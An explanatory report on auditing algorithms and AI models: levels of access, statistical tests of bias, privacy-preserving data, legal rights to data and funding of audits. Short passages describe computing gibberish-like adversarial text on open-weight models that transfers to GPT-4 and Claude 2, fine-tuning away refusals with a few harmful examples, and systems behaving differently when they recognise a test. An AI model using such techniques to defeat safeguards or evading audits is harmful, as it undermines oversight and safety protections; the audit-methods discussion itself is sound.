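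Dangerous capabilities are harder to verify this way than selection rates. Without revealing the hidden questions, a proof could show that a committed model answered 15 of 21 correctly, but not that the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or that the company tried hard enough to get good answers. It also could not confirm the central figure in Anthropic's biology exercise, because a human grader decided that the report deserved no more than 3 out of 10.

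## How much access an assessor needs

A researcher who can only send questions to a model learns less about it than someone who holds its parameters, but how often the difference matters is debatable. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. It reports that Google took the opposite side in 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, by arguing that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

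### The case against relying on outputs

White-box access lets an auditor see a model's parameters and internal calculations as well as its outputs, and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues also discuss "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the system was built and is used, such as training data, documents and the results of the company's own tests. When they wrote, external audits of the leading models had mostly been black-box.

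Their argument is most convincing for rare failures. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which requests might cause trouble. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which small changes to a request push the model towards a forbidden answer. Researchers calculated several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models with public parameters, then found that the same text worked on the closed models. Such text often looks like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

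Several studies have found that further training on a few harmful examples removes almost all of a model's protection against dangerous requests. An auditor who can retrain a model can therefore look for dangerous knowledge that refusals would otherwise keep out of its answers.

White-box access might also help show that a fault is absent. An auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views could try a thousand conversations and find no pandering, but the next one might contain some. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple program to guess from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If its guesses are no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the program may have missed a signal, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

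Documents can also help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that a company trained its model on answers from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can test for biases that group may have passed on.

The main risk of giving auditors access to a model's parameters is that they could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely on the company's servers without copying anything, or work in a secure room on its premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Remote testing would need careful design, because someone who collects enough of the model's internal values may be able to reconstruct it.

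### The reply that harm shows in outputs

Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejected the paper's five objections to black-box audits in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024).

| Objection by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors have to guess which inputs matter | They can use all the available records of real decisions |
| Auditors cannot study a system's parts separately | An audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
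| A system can pass a test and still reason badly | The reasoning is unimportant if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on outputs are unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| Outputs reveal little about how to fix a fault | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

The first reply only partly addresses the criticism. Casper and colleagues objected to audits in which the tester invents the inputs, whereas O'Neil works from records of how a system treated real people. She gets those records because a company cooperates or a regulator requires it. Her reply therefore supports the use of outputs, but it does not show that an outsider can assess a system with little access.

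The earlier cases mostly support her on bias in ordinary decisions. The audit of pymetrics' code did not reveal the racial gaps that later appeared in records of real recommendations, and Amsterdam's engineers did not foresee whom their own welfare model would wrongly flag in the pilot.

Her approach is much weaker for rare but serious failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 past requests has only about a 10% chance of containing even one. When a sample of n requests contains no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A service that answers ten million requests a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day even if a sample of 10,000 records contains no failures. People who want dangerous answers also keep rewording a request until something works, and an assessor cannot tell from earlier records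 whether they will succeed.

The cause of a fault can matter too. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions, as O'Neil would expect. But the law allows software to reduce emission controls in some cases, so investigators also needed the firmware or an admission to establish why Volkswagen's software had done so.

### A minimum, and how to decide what else to ask for

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access to the finished model, and that any further access should depend on the question under investigation. The paper counts observing a hiring system's ratings of real applicants as black-box access, so O'Neil's method would qualify.

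Besides the finished model, a company could disclose its training data, its training procedure and the design of the model without its parameters. All three can reveal problems. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's feed gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a like, and the company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen this weighting earlier could have asked the company to justify it. But the same data or design can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system in use.

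A system that recognises a test can behave differently during it, so the results of a black-box audit may not match the system's behaviour in practice. Cen and Alur overstate the method's reliability when they write that this match is guaranteed, and they list protection against manipulation as future work.

They decide what else an auditor needs by treating an audit as a statistical test that begins with a presumption. Suppose a rule allows one group's selection rate to exceed another's by at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company fails only when the data show a gap of more than 5 points. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company passes only when the data show a gap of less than 5 points. In the invented cases below, the plausible range leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.

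| Measured gap | Applicants per group | Plausible range of the true gap | Result if presumed compliant | Result if presumed in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | −9 to 15 points | Pass | Fail |
| 3 points | 10,000 | 1.8 to 4.2 points | Pass | Pass |
| 10 points | 100 | −2 to 22 points | Pass | Fail |
| 10 points | 10,000 | 8.8 to 11.2 points | Fail | Fail |

With only 100 applicants per group, the result depends entirely on whether the auditor presumes the company is compliant or requires it to prove that it is. The presumption also affects how much data the company has reason to hand over, which is as little as possible if it is presumed compliant and more if it must prove compliance.

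New York City's Local Law 144 requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but does not specify whether the auditor should presume compliance. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, a fair tool might therefore never produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplies.

Since that law concerns outcomes, they see no clear need for more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows what mix of people applies, which is a demanding condition. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The true gap between men and women in the model's predictions was one percentage point. They then estimated the gap using people from each of the other states, as an auditor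 without the Californian data might. The estimates were off by 13 percentage points on average, and with data from six of the states, the auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's fairness.

They also proved that such an error can be as large as the difference between the two populations. For example, a model might treat men and women equally unless an applicant has some unusual feature, in which case it accepts only the women. If no real applicant has the feature but 10% of the auditor's invented ones do, the auditor will measure a 10-point gap in acceptance rates that doesn't exist among real applicants.

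### How privacy measures distort an audit

Testing on real records would avoid using the wrong population, but the records' owners often alter or withhold part of the data to protect the people in it. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) uses simulated audits to measure how much this reduces an audit's accuracy.

The researchers used two datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 and the other covering 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years and another to predict who had public health insurance. They then measured the gap between white people and a disadvantaged group, defined as Black people in Georgia and Black or Native American people in New York. For parole, the gap was the difference in how often the model predicted reoffending. For insurance,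 it was the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers created a second version of each case with a large gap. They assigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and everyone else to the white group.

They simulated three levels of access:

- At level A, the auditor sees only counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had such counts when it investigated a fraud model for childcare benefits in 2021.
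- At level B, the auditor has individual records and the model's predictions, as ProPublica did for COMPAS.
- At level C, the auditor has individual records but no predictions. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, trains a copy on part of the data and audits the copy.

The researchers first audited the intact data over 100 random splits to get a 95% range for each gap. They then degraded the data and calculated the share of new estimates that fell within that range. An estimate outside the range isn't always misleading, since an auditor who measures a gap of 9 points instead of 7 will probably reach the same conclusion.

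Level A used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that the result reveals almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. A number called epsilon sets the amount of noise. In this method the average error per count is 1/epsilon, or 20 people when epsilon is 0.05 and one person when it is 1. The table shows the share of estimates within the range for the versions with a large gap.

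| Records in the audit | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, all 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance, all 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

The published figures for the small-gap versions are identical for 5,000 and 1,000 records, which is probably a copying error.

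With all the records, even strong privacy protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Much of the accuracy lost in the smaller samples must come from sampling, because an error of one person hardly changes a count of several hundred. Zaccour and colleagues judged that an auditor with 1,000 records would still be very unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion if epsilon was at least 0.5.

However, counts limit the questions an auditor can answer. For example, a single table of counts for all of pymetrics' jobs would hide the gaps in individual jobs, with or without noise. To examine those gaps, auditors need individual records, which are much easier to spoil. The next table gives the lowest and highest share of estimates within the range across the four cases.

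| Change to the data | Level B (with predictions) | Level C (without predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of records shared | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Only 3% of records shared | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| Least important variable removed | 12–93% | under 1%–66% |
| Six least important variables removed | under 1%–92% | under 1%–65% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | under 1%–65% |
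| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | under 1%–73% | under 1%–71% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 0–7% | 0–8% |

Small samples sometimes reversed the finding. When the parole model's true gap disadvantaged Black people by 7 points, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and in 25% of samples of 500.

Removing variables harms an audit when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. An auditor who doesn't know which variables the model uses may not notice that some are missing. The model's owner can avoid the problem by attaching the model's predictions to the records before removing anything.

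With the same number of test records, an auditor who trained a copy of the model did about as well as one who had the real predictions. But training the copy takes additional records. For parole, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data than the original audit for 90% of the estimates to fall within the range. The auditor would also have to know the model's type and settings, which few owners disclose.

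The synthetic records did worst. A program called a generator learns the patterns in real data, then produces records of invented people that fit those patterns. All four generators tested understated the racial gaps. One, PrivBayes, made the groups look almost equal whether the true gap was small or large.

The large-gap versions are an artificial test, because the researchers assigned race according to the model's prediction. In real data, race is usually connected to a prediction through other variables, such as past arrests, and a generator might reproduce that connection better or worse. The simulations tested one defect at a time and compared only two groups. Zaccour and colleagues expect that an audit of smaller groups, such as Black women, would need more detailed data, and they say that even good data must include at least several hundred records per group.

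*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) recommends that owners publish noisy counts as a minimum and let auditors analyse complete records in a secure environment. It also advises taking any gap found in imperfect data seriously, because incomplete data usually hides disparities. However, in the paper's simulations, missing values sometimes exaggerated the gap when the groups were nearly equal.

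### A synthetic dataset built for the audit

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues nevertheless propose that companies give auditors synthetic data. P2NIA, short for Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing, works as follows.

1. The auditor tells the company which group to study and how many records to supply.
2. The company runs its model on its own records.
3. It either adds noise to those records or uses them to train a generator.
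4. It sends the noisy or synthetic records to the auditor, who calculates the gap.

The noise method is a version of randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. For a column with k possible values, the company keeps each true value with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the others. For a yes-or-no column and an epsilon (ε) of 1, p is 0.73. If 40% of the released values are "yes", the auditor can work out the true share, which is (0.40 − 0.27)/(0.73 − 0.27), or about 28%, without knowing whether any particular "yes" is real.

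The researchers made the synthetic version with two generators that let the user specify which patterns to preserve. They chose the relationships between a person's group, the true outcome and the model's prediction, because the usual measures of bias depend only on those relationships.

This choice explains much of the apparent conflict with Zaccour and colleagues, who tested generators that imitated a dataset as a whole. A generator that has to reproduce dozens of patterns may lose the one the auditor needs. P2NIA preserves that pattern, but only for questions the auditor asked in advance. An auditor who requested data about sex and later wanted to check Black women, or each job separately, could not rely on the answer. The synthetic records therefore offer little more than a noisy table of counts would. The remaining disagreement is over whether synthetic data can ever replace real records,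 and for an open-ended investigation Zaccour and colleagues have the better evidence.

P2NIA's own results are also weaker than they look. In tests on two sets of US census data, it estimated the gap between men and women much more accurately than a black-box auditor did. But that auditor filled in every characteristic at random, ignoring how common each value was, and a real auditor could do better. Most of the tests also used an epsilon of 10, which is weak privacy protection because one person's presence in the data can change the probability of a given release by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With stronger protection the estimates became less accurate, and on one dataset the generators gave unstable results.

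The audit also relies on the company's honesty, since the company picks the records, runs the model and creates the synthetic data. The auditor can't verify the result just by sending the synthetic people to the live system, because the generator invents their predictions too, so a mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty. Check queries or a cryptographic proof might help, but P2NIA includes neither.

Lighthouse Reports had more success with artificial data in Rotterdam, perhaps because the city's real model calculated the scores, so the data did not have to preserve every link between group and outcome.

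### Who may lawfully look

Many researchers could test a system from outside but risk legal trouble if they do. Platforms usually ban automated data collection in their terms of service, and they can change those terms at any time. TikTok allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but banned all automated extraction by the end of 2022.

In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Some have not attempted audits for this reason, according to *New Paper*, in which the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports introduces its legal study. In March 2020, in a case Sandvig had brought, a US court ruled that researchers do not commit a crime by creating fictitious accounts on employment sites to look for discrimination, even if the sites' terms forbid it.

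Despite that ruling, a company can still threaten to sue for breach of contract, and many researchers cannot afford to defend themselves even if they would win. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended a study of Instagram under pressure from the platform's owner. Consumer Reports wants legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and changes to contract and copyright law.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to data. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these companies must assess the risks they create, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT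 to the list of services subject to these duties, classing ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI models.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers both public data, such as visible posts, and data that only the company holds, such as user profiles or the results of its internal experiments. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a talk about this by Katrin Weller of the German social-science institute GESIS. As of September 16, 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

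Applicants must be vetted researchers at an academic institution, free of commercial interests, and must study a "systemic risk" to the EU. They need a data management plan, a privacy assessment and certified security standards. Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the decision. Researchers outside the EU can also apply.

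Requests for public data go to the platforms, which disagree about what counts as public and do not always answer. According to Bruns, few researchers have succeeded with either kind of request.

The Commission has enforced the Act's transparency rules at least once, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. This was its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The US government has since announced that it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In December 2026 the Commission secured binding commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026).

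The Act would not help anyone examine a hiring tool, a court's risk score or a welfare model. Researchers who want to study such systems depend on the owner, a records law or a judge. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but the authorities refused access, so it could publish only its method and its human-rights findings. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court over a face-recognition system that police were supposed to use only to find fugitives. Experts appointed in the case found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recounts both cases.

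### Who pays for assessments

Some tests cost very little, such as one that measured Meta's ad delivery system with $1,440 of ads. Audits that need an owner's records or code take more time and negotiation, and the owner often pays for them, as pymetrics and Meta did. An owner that pays can influence which questions the auditor asks.

If no owner pays for an audit and no law requires one, there may be none. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade, and only ten to fifteen under a stricter definition. They found no fully published outside audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. By comparison, the United Kingdom had 524 firms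 offering AI assurance services in 2024.

The count is approximate. It includes audits that an owner or funder commissioned, and the listed cases include two unreleased reports, so the number of published audits may be even lower. Some audits may also be missing from the count. The people who made it belong to Eticas, which carried out several of the audits and would benefit if funders paid for more.

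One of the unreleased reports concerns a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. An international funder prompted the audit, and Eticas had broad access to the data. The model predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000 children. Its headline accuracy score was 0.94, meaning it ranked a separated child above one who was not separated 94% of the time. But at the alert threshold, it missed 27% of the children who were later separated. It was built to flag the highest-scoring 5%, or 50 in every 1,000 children, and about 48 of those 50 would not have been separated. Children from indigenous communities received higher scores even though the model did not use indigenous status.

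Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on the findings, and they assume the system is still scoring children. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. That report shows that the system most often underestimates the risk for women under 40.

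Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development. To their knowledge, none makes an independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. They propose that funders do so, include the cost in each project's budget and require publication in the contract before anyone knows the results. Funders may be reluctant, since a bad result would reflect badly on their choice of project. The publication clause may therefore matter more than the money, because the child-welfare audit had a funder's backing and good access to data, but outsiders could not read it.
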